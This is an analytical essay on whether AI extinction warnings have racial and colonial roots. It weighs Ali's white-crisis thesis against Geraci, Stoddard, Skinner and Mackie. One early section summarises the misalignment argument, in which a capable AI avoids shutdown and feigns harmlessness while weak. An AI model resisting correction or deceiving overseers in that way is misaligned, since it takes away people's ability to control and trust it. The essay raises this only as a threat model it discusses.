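# Racial and colonial framings in AI risk discourse

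## Background on AI extinction warnings, race and genealogy

AI risk discourse is the public and scholarly discussion of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including the possibility that people lose control of it. Its gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some scholars of race, religion and technology argue that these warnings have a racial and colonial history. In their view, old fears of losing white dominance, eugenicists' ranking of human beings and the experience of colonial conquest helped shape what people now say about machines. The best-known argument comes from Syed Mustafa Ali, who holds that racial crisis contributed to stories of an AI apocalypse but does not say that it caused them.

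### The argument for catastrophe

Stripped of imagery, the warning is an argument in four steps.

1. AI systems become more capable than people at most things that matter. This could happen quickly, because a system as good as a human engineer could work on improving its own successors.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that their makers or users did not intend. The usual word for this is misalignment.
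3. Such systems resist correction. Nearly any aim is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and commands more resources, so a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown, and to behave well for as long as it is weak.
4. People lose control for good, and may die out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's stock example is a system tasked with making paperclips that uses up the Earth's resources, including people, to make more of them. In *The AI Apocalypse*, the essayist Ruby Thelot (2026) retells the example, attributes the argument to the "doomers", a pessimistic faction of AI researchers, and names Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as the writers they draw on. The argument had reached a much wider public some years earlier, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave newspapers their own versions. Thelot's retelling is mostly fair, but it applies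 the term "instrumental convergence" too narrowly, to a system that feigns harmlessness until it is strong. The term refers to the more general claim that very different final aims lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

No step in the argument mentions a people, a colony or a god. A critic who thinks race matters here has to look for it elsewhere, for instance in why certain audiences find the steps persuasive or in what those audiences imagine at each step.

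### Apocalypse and millennium

Much of the criticism starts from religion. CenSAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021), a dictionary entry from a British centre that studies apocalyptic movements, defines apocalypticism in popular usage as the belief that the destruction of the world is likely or near, usually amid social, political and religious upheaval. Believers traditionally saw this destruction as part of a divine plan, but secular writers now use the word without implying such a plan.

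Millenarianism adds a happy ending, the collective salvation of a group or of everyone. The scholar Catherine Wessinger's influential definition, which CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) adopts, allows the salvation to be earthly, heavenly or a blend of the two. It also takes in secular cases, such as groups that expect visitors from space to put things right. (Some scholars keep "millennialism" for a peaceful arrival of the new age and "millenarianism" for a violent one. Usage is not settled.)

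Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, found this pattern in popular science books about robots. He calls such writing, which promises machine-made upheaval followed by salvation, "Apocalyptic AI". *Apocalyptic AI* identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live there. It finds a counterpart to each in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books, published between 1988 and 2005, are treated as the genre's principal texts in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010). In these books, alienation comes from having a body, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. The new world is cyberspace. A computer replaces the purified body: people will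 copy, or "upload", their minds into it, and the dead may come back as simulations. Moravec and Kurzweil are as certain of this future as the earlier apocalyptic thinkers were of theirs, but they base their certainty on evolution and the exponential improvement of computers instead of God's plan.

Geraci's 2010 article presents these beliefs as a result of the Judaeo-Christian background, not merely as similar to it, and uses Japan as a comparison. In Japan, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots, the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, and the public welcomed robots without the promise of escape from the body. Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own. But it is at least the right kind of evidence, because it bears on what would have been different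 without the religious background, which a list of parallels cannot do.

None of this applies neatly to extinction warnings, because Moravec and Kurzweil were offering hope. Moravec expected that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that intelligent machines would first give people a comfortable life rather like Eden. A warning of extinction alone includes no such promise. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, an excerpt from a later book, Geraci makes the relevant distinction about Hollywood's end-of-the-world films, which he calls "eschatological" (about last things) rather than properly apocalyptic because no new world follows the end of the old one.

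Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, sharpens the contrast between apocalypse and extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction leaves a universe with nobody in it to care about morality. Moynihan, who has written a history of the idea of human extinction, concedes that the two get mixed. Some people who fear misaligned AI also hope that a well-aligned system would solve humanity's problems once and for all, a hope close to the old expectation of a thousand happy years.

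Thelot's treatment shows how easily the difference can be overlooked. Thelot sets out six stages, from a soiled world through prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger and rescue to utopia, and finds an AI version of each. But the prophecy of escape from the body comes from Kurzweil's side and the mortal danger from Yudkowsky's, so Thelot partly assembled the complete script. Bostrom, whom Thelot counts among those who draw on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits, may come closest to accepting both the prophecy and the danger. The template is also very loose, and it can fit real dangers such as asteroid impacts. Thelot's own secular example is an approaching asteroid that scientists work out how to divert at the last second.

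### Race, whiteness and coloniality

These critics use "race" to mean a social category. Societies sort people by ancestry and appearance, rank the groups and come to see the result as natural. In the late eighteenth century, for example, the German anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach divided humanity into five varieties. He named one of them "Caucasian" after the Caucasus mountains, whose southern slopes he thought produced the most beautiful people. Race is still real in the sense that it has shaped laws, borders and wages.

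Whiteness is the social position at the top of that ranking, and it is a product of history. People who hold it count as standard human beings, while everyone else counts as a member of a race. Scholars often write of people "racialised as white" to stress that people sort one another into races and that the boundaries between races change.

Coloniality means the hierarchies of power and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. For example, fifty years after a colony wins independence, the institutions that lend it money, judge its science and set its technical standards may still rank peoples roughly as the empire did.

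### White crisis

White crisis is the recurring belief that white dominance is under threat from non-white peoples. In *From White to Western*, the geographer Alastair Bonnett (2003) traces British writing that expressed this belief between 1890 and 1930. The timing is curious, since Britain then ruled nearly a quarter of the planet's land. Charles Pearson, an educationalist and politician, argued in the 1890s that white expansion had already ended. He blamed Chinese and African birth rates, the unsuitability of the wet tropics for white settlers, and the effect of city life on human character.

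The most famous book of the type is American: Stoddard's (1920) *The Rising Tide of Color Against White World-Supremacy*, which was reprinted five times within ten months. Bonnett points out in *Whiteness in Crisis* that the boorish Tom Buchanan recommends a thinly disguised version of it over dinner in F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*.

Lothrop Stoddard, who had a Harvard doctorate, argued that civilisation is an effect of heredity and that the white race has the best heredity. He believed that the First World War, which he called "the White Civil War", had weakened that race, and that cheap transport had abolished the distances that used to keep peoples apart. He considered conquest by Asian armies possible, but thought migration was worse because it lasts. He predicted that newcomers who could live on less would undercut the whites of California, Australia and eventually Europe,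 and in the end replace or absorb them.

Stoddard was nonetheless willing to see white political control of Asia end, and he described Asians as gifted peoples. His condition was that Asians stay out of white countries, Africa and Latin America. His plan is a clear example of coloniality, in which the racial hierarchy remains after formal colonial rule ends.

The final chapter, "The Crisis of the Ages", reads uncomfortably like a modern text on existential risk. Stoddard argues that earlier civilisations fell only locally, so some vigorous people elsewhere could always start again. Now, he says, the world is a single system, and a collapse would be final because nobody would be left outside it to rebuild. He believes the future of the species is at stake: "A million years of human evolution might go uncrowned". He argues that the living owe it to the dead and the unborn to prevent this, and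 that time is short.

The two arguments differ in important ways. The potential that Stoddard wants to save belongs to the "germ-plasm" of one race, and his chapter's argument depends on that premise. In the four-step argument, AI is dangerous because it is more able than people. In Stoddard's account, migrants win through numbers and low wages, and he insists throughout that the losing side is superior in ability. The resemblance also doesn't show that anyone who worries about AI got the idea from Stoddard, even indirectly.

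The fear extended to other white people. Bonnett finds in the British books a contradictory wish to defend the white racial community while attacking "the masses", most of whom were white. These writers meant to affirm white identity but exposed how little solidarity it could supply. Stoddard shows the same contradiction. He calls Bolshevism "the traitor within the gates" and "a war of the hand against the brain", and says it threatens to put the ignorant in charge and kill off the able. He also wanted to curb migration by "lower human types" between white countries. Madison Grant, who wrote the introduction to Stoddard's book, divided Europeans into Nordics, Alpines and Mediterraneans, and ranked Nordics highest.

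This literature contained two fears, one of foreign peoples and one of the lower classes at home. Anyone who traces the fear of AI to white crisis should specify which of the two they mean. A machine that escapes its makers' control resembles an insubordinate workforce at least as much as a foreign migration.

Bonnett adds that the idea of "the West" developed alongside and after this literature. It offered an identity less crudely racial than whiteness, though not necessarily less exclusive. Critics of AI risk discourse can use this history to explain why present-day authors might continue a racial theme without mentioning race. They may be right, but if they count racial language as evidence of the theme and its absence as evidence of a disguise, no text could count against their theory, and they need some other kind of proof.

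### Genealogy and three questions

A genealogy is an account of how an idea arose, told to explain, criticise or justify it. Moynihan describes a well-known dispute over a critical genealogy. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was a secular version of Christian teaching about the end of history, and was therefore illegitimate in an age that claimed to have abandoned dogma. Moynihan calls this move "genealogical undermining", which means attacking an idea's rational credentials by pointing to its origins outside reason.

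Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in 1964 that the idea of progress developed as the apocalypse kept failing to arrive and people's own insights and inventions accumulated, and was not taken from Christian doctrine. Christianity had, however, left Europeans expecting history as a whole to have a direction, and they used the new idea to meet that expectation. On this view, the religious past explains why people take the idea of progress too far, but does not discredit the idea itself.

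Moynihan takes the same view of AI, that religious echoes are a reason to look for distortion in how people frame the danger but not to think the danger is unreal. Moynihan is a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so has some stake in the matter, though this does not affect the merits of the argument.

People who argue about racial and colonial framings of AI risk often confuse three questions: where an idea came from, whose interests it serves, and whether it is true. Each requires different evidence. Historians trace an idea's origins through documents that show who read whom. Identifying the interests it serves requires looking at who gains money, attention or influence when others accept it. Whether the AI warning is true depends on what the systems can do, which aims they pursue and whether people can correct them.

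Thelot moves between all three within one short essay. Thelot concludes from the parallels with scripture that the warnings matter less for policy than "as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". The essay later turns to interests, complaining that the visionaries of AI are overwhelmingly Western and male and that the salvation they offer is for those who can afford it. Even if all of that is correct, a misaligned system could still be dangerous. Geraci is more careful, and studies the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil as a force in public life "whether or not they are plausible".

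Stoddard's claim that civilisation is the product of superior white heredity is a useful test, because the temptation to infer that a claim is false from whom it served is strongest here. The claim served white settlers and employers of white labour rather unevenly. What shows it to be false is the evidence geneticists and historians have found about heredity and civilisations, not whom it served.

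The origin of a belief can still bear on its truth in one kind of case, where the belief rests only on an inherited fear. Discovering this removes the belief's support, and philosophers call an argument of this form a debunking argument. To use one against the AI warning, a critic would have to show that the warning rests on the fear and not on the four steps.

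## Ali's argument linking AI apocalypticism to white crisis

Syed Mustafa Ali, a computing scholar at the Open University in Britain, presented the argument in April 2018 at a conference in Bedford on AI and apocalypticism. His article *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk", or The Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was published in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. It begins by criticizing Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI, because Ali thinks Geraci is right about religion but barely discusses race.

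### What Geraci left out

Ali found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted. In his 2010 book, Geraci says he will connect texts with class, ethnicity, family and work, then sets most of these aside. He writes that Apocalyptic AI reflects "our traditionally religious concerns". Ali argues that "our" refers to Europeans and their descendants, and that Geraci presents their religious history as everybody's.

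Ali thinks the omission matters most where Geraci writes about the body and Islam. People who uploaded their minds would leave behind their skin, one of the chief markers of race, so Ali doubts that a theory of disembodiment can ignore race. Geraci also treats the Islamic world as a source of ideas, such as alchemy and the artificial humanoid, but never as the enemy against which Christian Europe defined itself.

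Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, call Ali's article a "powerful remonstrance" and accept that Geraci's analysis "misses the history and politics of race and colonialism". The journal's editor, Petersen (2019), describes the article in a single neutral sentence in *Transversality, Apocalyptic AI, and Racial Science*. Both pieces are introductions, where editors rarely attack their contributors, and neither examines Ali's larger claim that white crisis helped to produce AI apocalypticism. The omission suggests that Geraci's account may be incomplete, but it does not establish that white crisis is the missing explanation.

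### The argument in steps

Ali does not number his steps. In order, they are roughly these.

1. Conquest after 1492 created a world system in which Europeans counted as fully human and other peoples as less than human. This hierarchy outlasted formal colonial rule.
2. The hierarchy has older, religious roots. Christian Europe formed its identity in war with Islam, and apocalyptic prophecy was part of that war.
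3. When non-white peoples contest the hierarchy, it survives in new terms. Ali calls this pattern algorithmic racism.
4. Such a contest is under way again, and people racialised as white feel it as a threat. This is the present white crisis.
5. Apocalyptic AI descends from Western Christian apocalypticism, and its community is predominantly white, male and Western.
6. Transhumanism supplies the new terms. As non-white people win recognition as human, people racialised as white become transhuman.
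7. White crisis therefore contributes to the transhumanist project, and talk of existential risk from AI is best understood as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for maintaining white dominance.

The conclusion joins a claim about causes to a claim about purposes. Evidence for the one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

### Which world is ending

Ali uses "the world" to mean the global hierarchy that took shape in the sixteenth century, with the West at its core and everyone else at the periphery. He follows the decolonial theorist Walter Mignolo in stressing the violence that founded it, and he objects to accounts that describe the system only as capitalist. This is defensible as history, although Ali also cites scholars who find racial thinking in medieval Europe and even "proto-racism" in Greece and Rome, which makes 1492 a less clear starting point.

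It is harder to accept Ali's next proposal, that we think of end-of-the-world scenarios as being about the white-dominated world, however they are presented. That reading fits Stoddard, who said as much. But an AI that killed everyone would also kill everyone at the periphery. To show that writers who say "humanity" have only the West in mind, Ali would need evidence from their writing, but he mostly offers evidence about who they are.

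### From the Crusades to Kurzweil

Ali relies here on the historian Tomaž Mastnak, who argues that the Crusades, which began in 1095, gave Christian Europe a collective identity and a model for later conquests. Joachim of Fiore, a Cistercian monk who died in 1202, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, so that perfection would be reached within history. He also identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who had taken Jerusalem in 1187, as an Antichrist figure. Three centuries later, Columbus held Joachimite views and saw himself as a messianic figure who would help to liberate Jerusalem.

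Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, also discusses the Valladolid debate of 1550 and 1551 over the humanity of the peoples of the Americas. In Mastnak's reading, both main speakers, Bartolomé de las Casas and Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, reasoned with "the Turk" in mind. Sepúlveda had published an exhortation to war against the Turks in 1529.

Named people and datable texts support the lineage up to Columbus, but the link from Columbus to Kurzweil has much less historical support. Ali cites the critic Erik Davis, who sees Joachim's age of the Spirit in postwar visions of the information age, and the physicist Richard Jones, who hears "echoes" of Joachim in the title of Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He also quotes the futurist Kevin Kelly's remark that people who talk about information could be talking about the Holy Spirit. That remark is relevant only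 if the last age is that of the Spirit. The 2019 article calls it the age of the Son, a slip that the 2024 article corrects. These resemblances don't show that Kurzweil read Joachim or anyone who passed on his scheme, and Kurzweil divides history into six epochs, not three.

Ali thinks that if Joachim's idea did reach AI apocalypticism, the hostility to Islam came with it. He writes that the link between race, war and apocalypse around Joachim "seems to imply one" in later movements that descend from him. But he also finds Joachim's threefold pattern in Hegel, Comte and Marx. In *Decolonizing Information Narratives*, Ali (2017) finds it again in current theorists of the information society, such as Luciano Floridi and Christian Fuchs. If descent from Joachim carries a crusading spirit, Marx inherited it too, and so did the many anticolonial movements that learned from Marx. It's more plausible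 that an idea can be passed on without the attitudes that once accompanied it. Threefold schemes are also very easy to find, and Ali's own sequence of humanism, transhumanism and posthumanism is one.

Cold War anxiety about nuclear weapons is also a more immediate explanation for the mood of these books. Geraci had made this connection, while denying that military funding played any role. Ali acknowledges the nuclear anxiety but replies that Soviet communism was a short-lived enemy compared with Islam. That is true, but how long an enmity lasted doesn't show that it influenced a roboticist in the 1980s.

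### Algorithmic racism

Ali uses "algorithmic racism" as a metaphor for a ranking of peoples that persists while the reasons for it change, much as an algorithm can repeat the same steps on new material. Most people who use the phrase mean software that treats people differently by race. Ali lists the successive vocabularies for the ranking as religious, philosophical, scientific and cultural. The name for the people at the top also changed, from Christian to European to white and lately to Western. Bonnett's history of "the West" is good evidence for the last of these changes.

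The idea describes a real pattern. One colonial official might say that a people lack the true faith, a later one that they have the wrong skulls, and a third that their culture has not prepared them for self-government. The reasons have little in common, but all three officials rank peoples in the same order. A historian who studied each vocabulary separately could easily miss the shared ranking.

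But the metaphor doesn't specify who carries out the procedure or how anyone could tell that it had stopped. As Ali defines it, algorithmic racism "postulates the existence" of a process that links the episodes, so Ali assumes the process from the start. The 2019 article then offers continuity between the episodes as support for its thesis about AI, but only "if and when such phenomena are understood as iterative shifts". This is close to circular, because a reader who already sees the history as repetition will find repetition in it.

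Ali adds that his reading holds whether the promoters of Apocalyptic AI are liberal democrats or elitist libertarians. His theory may describe something deeper than their politics, or it may be unfalsifiable. To rule out the second possibility, Ali would have to describe a new way of distinguishing between beings that would not count as another round of racism.

### Moving the line of the human

Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist and anticolonial activist from Martinique, wrote that white colonisers drew a line between the people they considered human and everyone else. Ali's short conference paper *Transhumanism and/as Whiteness* (2017) was the first to propose that this line is moving upwards.

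| | Above the line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Older distinction | Human (European, white) | Subhuman (non-European, non-white) |
| Newer distinction | Transhuman (European, white) | Human (non-European, non-white) |

The paper does not mention existential risk. Ali first developed the argument to explain a hope, and applied it to the fear of existential risk two years later.

Ali suggests that the line began to move at least partly because "critical posthumanist" scholars objected that the supposedly universal human being was really a white European man. The dates fit this explanation poorly, because two essays he cites for such criticism, by Neil Badmington and Sylvia Wynter, came out in 2003. Moravec had already published an essay on intelligent machines in 1978 and *Mind Children* in 1988. Ali could trace the challenge back to Fanon, who was writing in the 1950s, but he would then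 need some evidence that Moravec had noticed it.

Ali makes most of his argument in the table's brackets. Moravec and Kurzweil do not reserve uploading for white people, so Ali has to show that the transhumans would in practice be white. He could argue more modestly that enhancement will cost money, that the rich will get it first, and that wealth still follows racial lines. That argument is plausible, but it applies equally to any expensive medicine and does not depend on a white crisis.

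Scholars who share much of Ali's view of race disagree about where machines belong in it. For Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, whose book Ali cites, whiteness keeps the position of the human, and machines take the place of non-white people below the line that marks who counts as human. Ali puts machines above that line. Cave and Dihal's *The Whiteness of AI* gives him some support, since it argues that people mostly portray intelligent machines as white. Still, if the same theory of race can place machines on either side of the line, the theory alone isn't evidence for Ali's version.

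### Contribution and causation

In the 2019 article, Ali frames the link between a crisis of whiteness and transhumanism "in terms of contribution rather than causation". He acknowledges that the crisis is not the only thing driving the transhumanist and posthumanist project, which he calls "over-determined in terms of its historical motivations and causes", and adds that people have long hoped to reach utopia through technology. In his view, the crisis gives the project "a sense of urgency" because transhumanism offers a technical "fix" for an anxious situation.

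Ali evidently means to deny that white crisis is the *sole* cause of transhumanism. Read literally, his contrast between causing and contributing fails, because a contributing cause is a cause. Philosophers often call an outcome "over-determined" when each of several causes would have been enough alone, as when two bullets strike a heart at the same moment. In that sense of the word, removing white crisis would have made no difference to transhumanism, so Ali must mean that many causes combined. His claim then implies that transhumanism would have been weaker or less urgent without white crisis, and a test of the claim has to examine that comparison.

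Ali says white crisis contributes to the transformation of humanism into posthumanism. His claim about existential risk is vaguer. He says that concerns about it are "entangled" with this transformation and that it is "prudent" to think of the discourse in these terms. Two things can be entangled without either having influenced the other, so anyone who cites Ali as having argued that racial crisis contributed to the fear of AI is attributing to him a more specific claim than he makes.

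Ali's claim about urgency is the easiest to check against dates. He sees the current crisis in Donald Trump's election, Brexit and the rise of the far right, which all came after Moravec's and Kurzweil's main books. He could appeal to an earlier crisis. One of his examples of white crisis writing, Ronald Segal's *The Race War*, was published in 1966, the year Geraci and Robinson give for Irving Good's paper on an "intelligence explosion". But if white crises occurred at the beginning, middle and end of a century, almost any idea from that century would coincide with one.

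### White, male and Western

Ali writes that the dominance of white Western men in the Apocalyptic AI community is "empirically demonstrable", with both quantitative and qualitative evidence. He cites his own work, including the 2017 conference paper, which contains no figures, and two 2010 blog posts by the rhetorician Dale Carrico. He is probably right about the writers whom Geraci studied, but surveys would be needed to establish who fears AI today.

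Ali's argument depends heavily on the premise that the community is mostly white, since it would otherwise be hard to describe the community's ideas as a response to white crisis. But the premise gives the argument little support, because most Western science and philosophy departments of the period were also mostly white, and they included people who thought Moravec was absurd. The premise therefore doesn't distinguish beliefs shaped by white crisis from beliefs that weren't.

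Better evidence would be letters, interviews or books in which transhumanists express unease about losing their racial position, as Stoddard did throughout his writing. The cultural theorist David Golumbia looked for similar evidence in a 2019 essay, which connects belief in artificial general intelligence with white supremacy through talk about IQ, and with the alt-right through overlapping membership in atheist circles. Ali mentions Golumbia's essay but looks for the connection in mainstream liberalism instead, where it is much harder to check.

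### Whose strategy?

Ali writes that the shift from human to transhuman is "intended to maintain" the old hierarchy, but doesn't say who intends it. By 2024, Ali treats whiteness itself as the agent, concluding that "whiteness as AI is attempting to occupy 'the God-spot'". As a social position, whiteness can't itself attempt anything, although the people who hold it can.

Ali offers no evidence that people planned the talk of an AI apocalypse together, and he probably doesn't believe they did. He could mean that the talk persists because it benefits those at the top, who then fund, publish and repeat it, whether or not any of them thinks about race. This kind of explanation is respectable, but it has to show who gained and how the gain kept the talk going.

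Ali comes closest to describing a mechanism when he writes of "white saviours" who appoint themselves to solve a problem arguably of their own making. His example is "Earth's Guardians", a feature in the March 2017 British edition of *Wired* with a photograph of six white Europeans. One photograph proves very little, but it is the right kind of evidence because it concerns who gets authority over a danger said to face everyone. A researcher could also check who receives the grants, who sits on the committees and whose objections lead to changes.

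Elsewhere Ali writes of a "dispositional bias", a habit formed over centuries of conflict that surfaces under pressure. This is more believable than a plan, but it makes "strategy" the wrong word. "Race war", which Ali recommends as a way to understand the whole development while insisting that it is not a conspiracy theory, is also wrong, because a war requires at least one side to be fighting.

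### AI as white supremacy

The 2024 article drops most of the earlier caution. It starts from two books that connect AI with empire. Yarden Katz, in *Artificial Whiteness*, describes AI as a tool of imperial interests and as an ideology that changes shape as whiteness does. Dan McQuillan, in *Resisting AI*, denies that AI is an apocalyptic technology and describes it as a supercharged bureaucracy that intensifies everyday cruelties, such as those in welfare systems. Ali thinks neither goes far enough, and suggests that AI may be an adaptation of whiteness itself and that "we should be thinking about AI as white supremacy".

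To make this argument, Ali turns to political theology, the study of how ideas about God and ideas about political power shape each other. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, a member of the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever can suspend the law, and argued that modern theories of the state had transferred God's powers to the lawgiver. Ali calls this position above the law the "God-spot". Following the scholar Jared Hickman, he holds that race was never a secular replacement for religion, because colonisers gave themselves a godlike place over other peoples. He concludes that if whiteness is now becoming the technological posthuman, and if that means becoming AI, then whiteness as AI is trying to take God's place.

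Ali supplies both "ifs" and supports them with the earlier argument about the moving line, so the 2024 conclusion can't be any firmer than the 2019 one. The 2024 conclusion also makes a different kind of claim, because it equates AI with white supremacy, whereas the 2019 one treated white crisis as a contributing factor.

Ali's definition of white supremacy makes his claim easier to defend than it looks. Following the philosopher Charles Mills, he takes white supremacy to be the unnamed political system that made the modern world what it is. Almost anything modern could then count as white supremacy, including vaccines and railways, and we would learn nothing particular about AI from the claim. His example of power above the law, the United States and China blocking a treaty against autonomous weapons, is also awkward for the claim because China's government does not obviously serve whiteness.

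The same article makes a more modest and much better point. "Apocalypse" originally meant an unveiling, and Ali suggests that machine learning is apocalyptic in this sense, because systems trained on a society's records reveal its racial, gendered and class violence to anyone willing to look. This point doesn't require a God-spot, and it is compatible with reforming AI, although Ali has doubts about reform and asks whether something colonial in itself can be decolonised.

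### People who want AI stopped

Ali's scheme fits Moravec and Kurzweil best, because they want to become machines. People who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone don't expect anyone, including white people, to end up above the line. Many of them want to stop AI development, which would keep everyone on the human side of the line and so wouldn't help white people cross it.

Ali's partial answer is that people in these circles see the same technology as both a mortal threat and a promise of abundance, and that apocalyptic belief has never excluded paradise. This fits people who fear a bad superintelligence and long for a good one, but not those who want the research banned permanently. His point about self-appointed saviours applies more widely, because a ban needs enforcers, and powerful states could use one to keep a technology from weaker states. But that objection is about whose interests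 a ban would serve, and it doesn't depend on any link to apocalyptic thinkers such as Joachim of Fiore.

At the end of the 2019 article, Ali sympathises with critics who call Apocalyptic AI a distraction, and he suspects that the real threat may be the quieter spread of devices that augment human intelligence. He also argues that the plausibility of Apocalyptic AI should be judged politically, not philosophically, theologically or scientifically. This can't be right for the warning about misalignment, because whether that warning is true depends on the machines, though politics will affect who builds them and who can switch them off.

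The 2024 article ends with a call to resist AI. Ali warns that some people are positioning the AI "god" to take over surveillance, control and even extermination. His model for resistance is the Butlerian Jihad, the revolt against thinking machines in the background to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. When the machine launches its crusades, he writes, "the wretched of the earth respond with jihād". Ali fears white supremacy in the form of a machine, which is different from Yudkowsky's fear of a machine with the wrong aims. But Ali drew on Fanon and the history of the Crusades to argue for a war against AI, so people can evidently fear AI without fearing for white dominance.

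## What it takes to show contribution rather than causation

"Contribution", the word Ali prefers to "causation", covers claims of very different strength. To say that racial crisis contributed to the fear of AI might mean only that both existed in the same decades, or that there would have been much less fear without the crisis. Historians of ideas and philosophers have developed ways to distinguish such claims, mostly in debates unrelated to AI or race.

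### Four levels of claim

| Level | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Two ideas appear in the same period, group or person | Dates, membership lists, biographies |
| Resemblance | Two ideas share a structure or imagery | Close comparison of texts, including texts nobody suspects of a connection |
| Transmission | One idea reached the holders of the other by a known path | Citations, letters, library records, teachers and their students |
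| Difference-making | Without the earlier idea, the later one would have been absent, weaker or different | Comparison with people, places or periods that lacked the earlier idea |

Co-occurrence alone is weak evidence of contribution, because nearly every idea that Americans had in 1920 co-occurred with white supremacism, including the idea of racial equality. A pairing becomes interesting only if it is more common than one would expect, for example if people who feared machines were more likely than their neighbours to fear non-white migration.

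Resemblance takes more work to establish, but it can settle little, as a dispute from the early twentieth century illustrates. The German jurist Georg Jellinek argued that the French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 came essentially from the bills of rights of the American states, and he matched passages to prove it. The French political scientist Émile Boutmy answered that the French Enlightenment, Rousseau above all, mattered as much. Carvalho (2023), in *Sur l’influence en histoire des idées*, points out that both men relied on comparing texts, and that later research found many intellectual compromises behind the Declaration. National pride was also involved, since Jellinek's account traced the Declaration to Germanic origins by way of the Reformation, though he insisted that he cared only about the truth.

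Even proven contact may not have made a difference. Eduard Bernstein, a German Marxist, began attending lectures at London's Fabian Society in 1888. The Fabians expected socialism to come through gradual reform, and by the late 1890s Bernstein's politics looked much like theirs. His friends had worried about the company he kept, and his supporters and opponents later agreed that he had come to see the world from an English point of view. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of the search for influences, uses the case to show that contact does not prove influence. The Swiss scholar Herbert Frei, who compared the two bodies of thought in detail, conceded that Bernstein might have become a reformist without the Fabians. Bo Gustafsson found that many people had held such views before Bernstein. If some of them had no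 contact with the Fabians, then the Fabians mattered less to Bernstein's views than his attendance at their lectures suggests.

The levels form only a rough ladder, because one idea can make a difference to another without resembling it, as when a book changes readers who loathe it.

### Skinner's three conditions

In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner set three conditions for saying that an earlier author, A, influenced a later one, B:

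1. Their doctrines are genuinely similar.
2. B could not have found the doctrine in anyone except A.
3. B did not arrive at it independently.

Hyrkkänen adds the obvious requirement that A came first.

Few claims of influence meet the second condition. Stoddard's chapter on the fate of the species resembles modern writing on existential risk in places, but a present-day author could have found the idea of an irrecoverable collapse in many books about nuclear war. The third condition can also rule out claims. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) reports in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which scientists made similar discoveries independently. Writers could surely also arrive independently at a story as simple as the servant who turns on the master.

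A historian who can't meet these conditions might relax them and speak of echoes instead. Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, called this looser usage "simply without content". He argues that if B resembles A only in ways that aren't distinctive of A, many other authors resemble B in the same ways, and nothing singles out A as the source. The claim then shows only that the historian thought of A while reading B. This is a problem for Ali, who relies partly on such echoes to link Joachim of Fiore to Kurzweil.

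Skinner was sceptical even when writers named their own influences, since they may be boasting of a fashionable connection or hiding a less respectable one. He also noted that a perfect match between two writers would not show influence, because if every idea in Locke turned up in the same words in Hobbes, we would say that Locke had copied Hobbes.

These standards are too strict for most purposes. Skinner asks the historian to exclude every alternative, when it is usually enough to show that the alternatives are less likely, and he later admitted that his early attack was philosophically ill-judged. His conditions also fit Ali's main claim poorly, because they concern two authors, whereas the claim is about a crisis, which people can feel without reading about it. A critic can fairly say that a mood spreads without being cited, but it still has to reach people somehow. As Hyrkkänen points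 out, referring to a social environment's "influence" doesn't explain how it reached them.

### Overdetermination and INUS conditions

When Ali calls transhumanism over-determined, he seems to mean that it has many causes, which is how scholars in the humanities, following Freud, often use the word. Philosophers use it more strictly, to mean that each cause was enough on its own, and a claim of contribution has to rule out that possibility.

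*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) gives the standard account of causes that work in combination. Its opening example is a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. It was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a good sprinkler. Nor was it necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one too. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

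More formally, let P be the result, A the suspected cause, X the other conditions that A needs, and Y all the other ways of getting P. Then A is an INUS condition of P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. To say that A actually caused P on some occasion usually commits us to more:

- A was present.
- X was present.
- Y was absent, apart from any part of it that itself includes A.

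Suppose A is white crisis and P is widespread fear of AI. X might include working computers, stories about rebellious machines and an audience used to hearing about the end of the world. Many people who write about racial influences on AI discourse argue only that A and X were present. The third requirement, that Y was absent, is harder to establish. If the computers, the stories and the memory of Hiroshima were enough to frighten people without any racial anxiety, then Y was present, and on Mackie's account white crisis did not cause the fear, even if it was also present.

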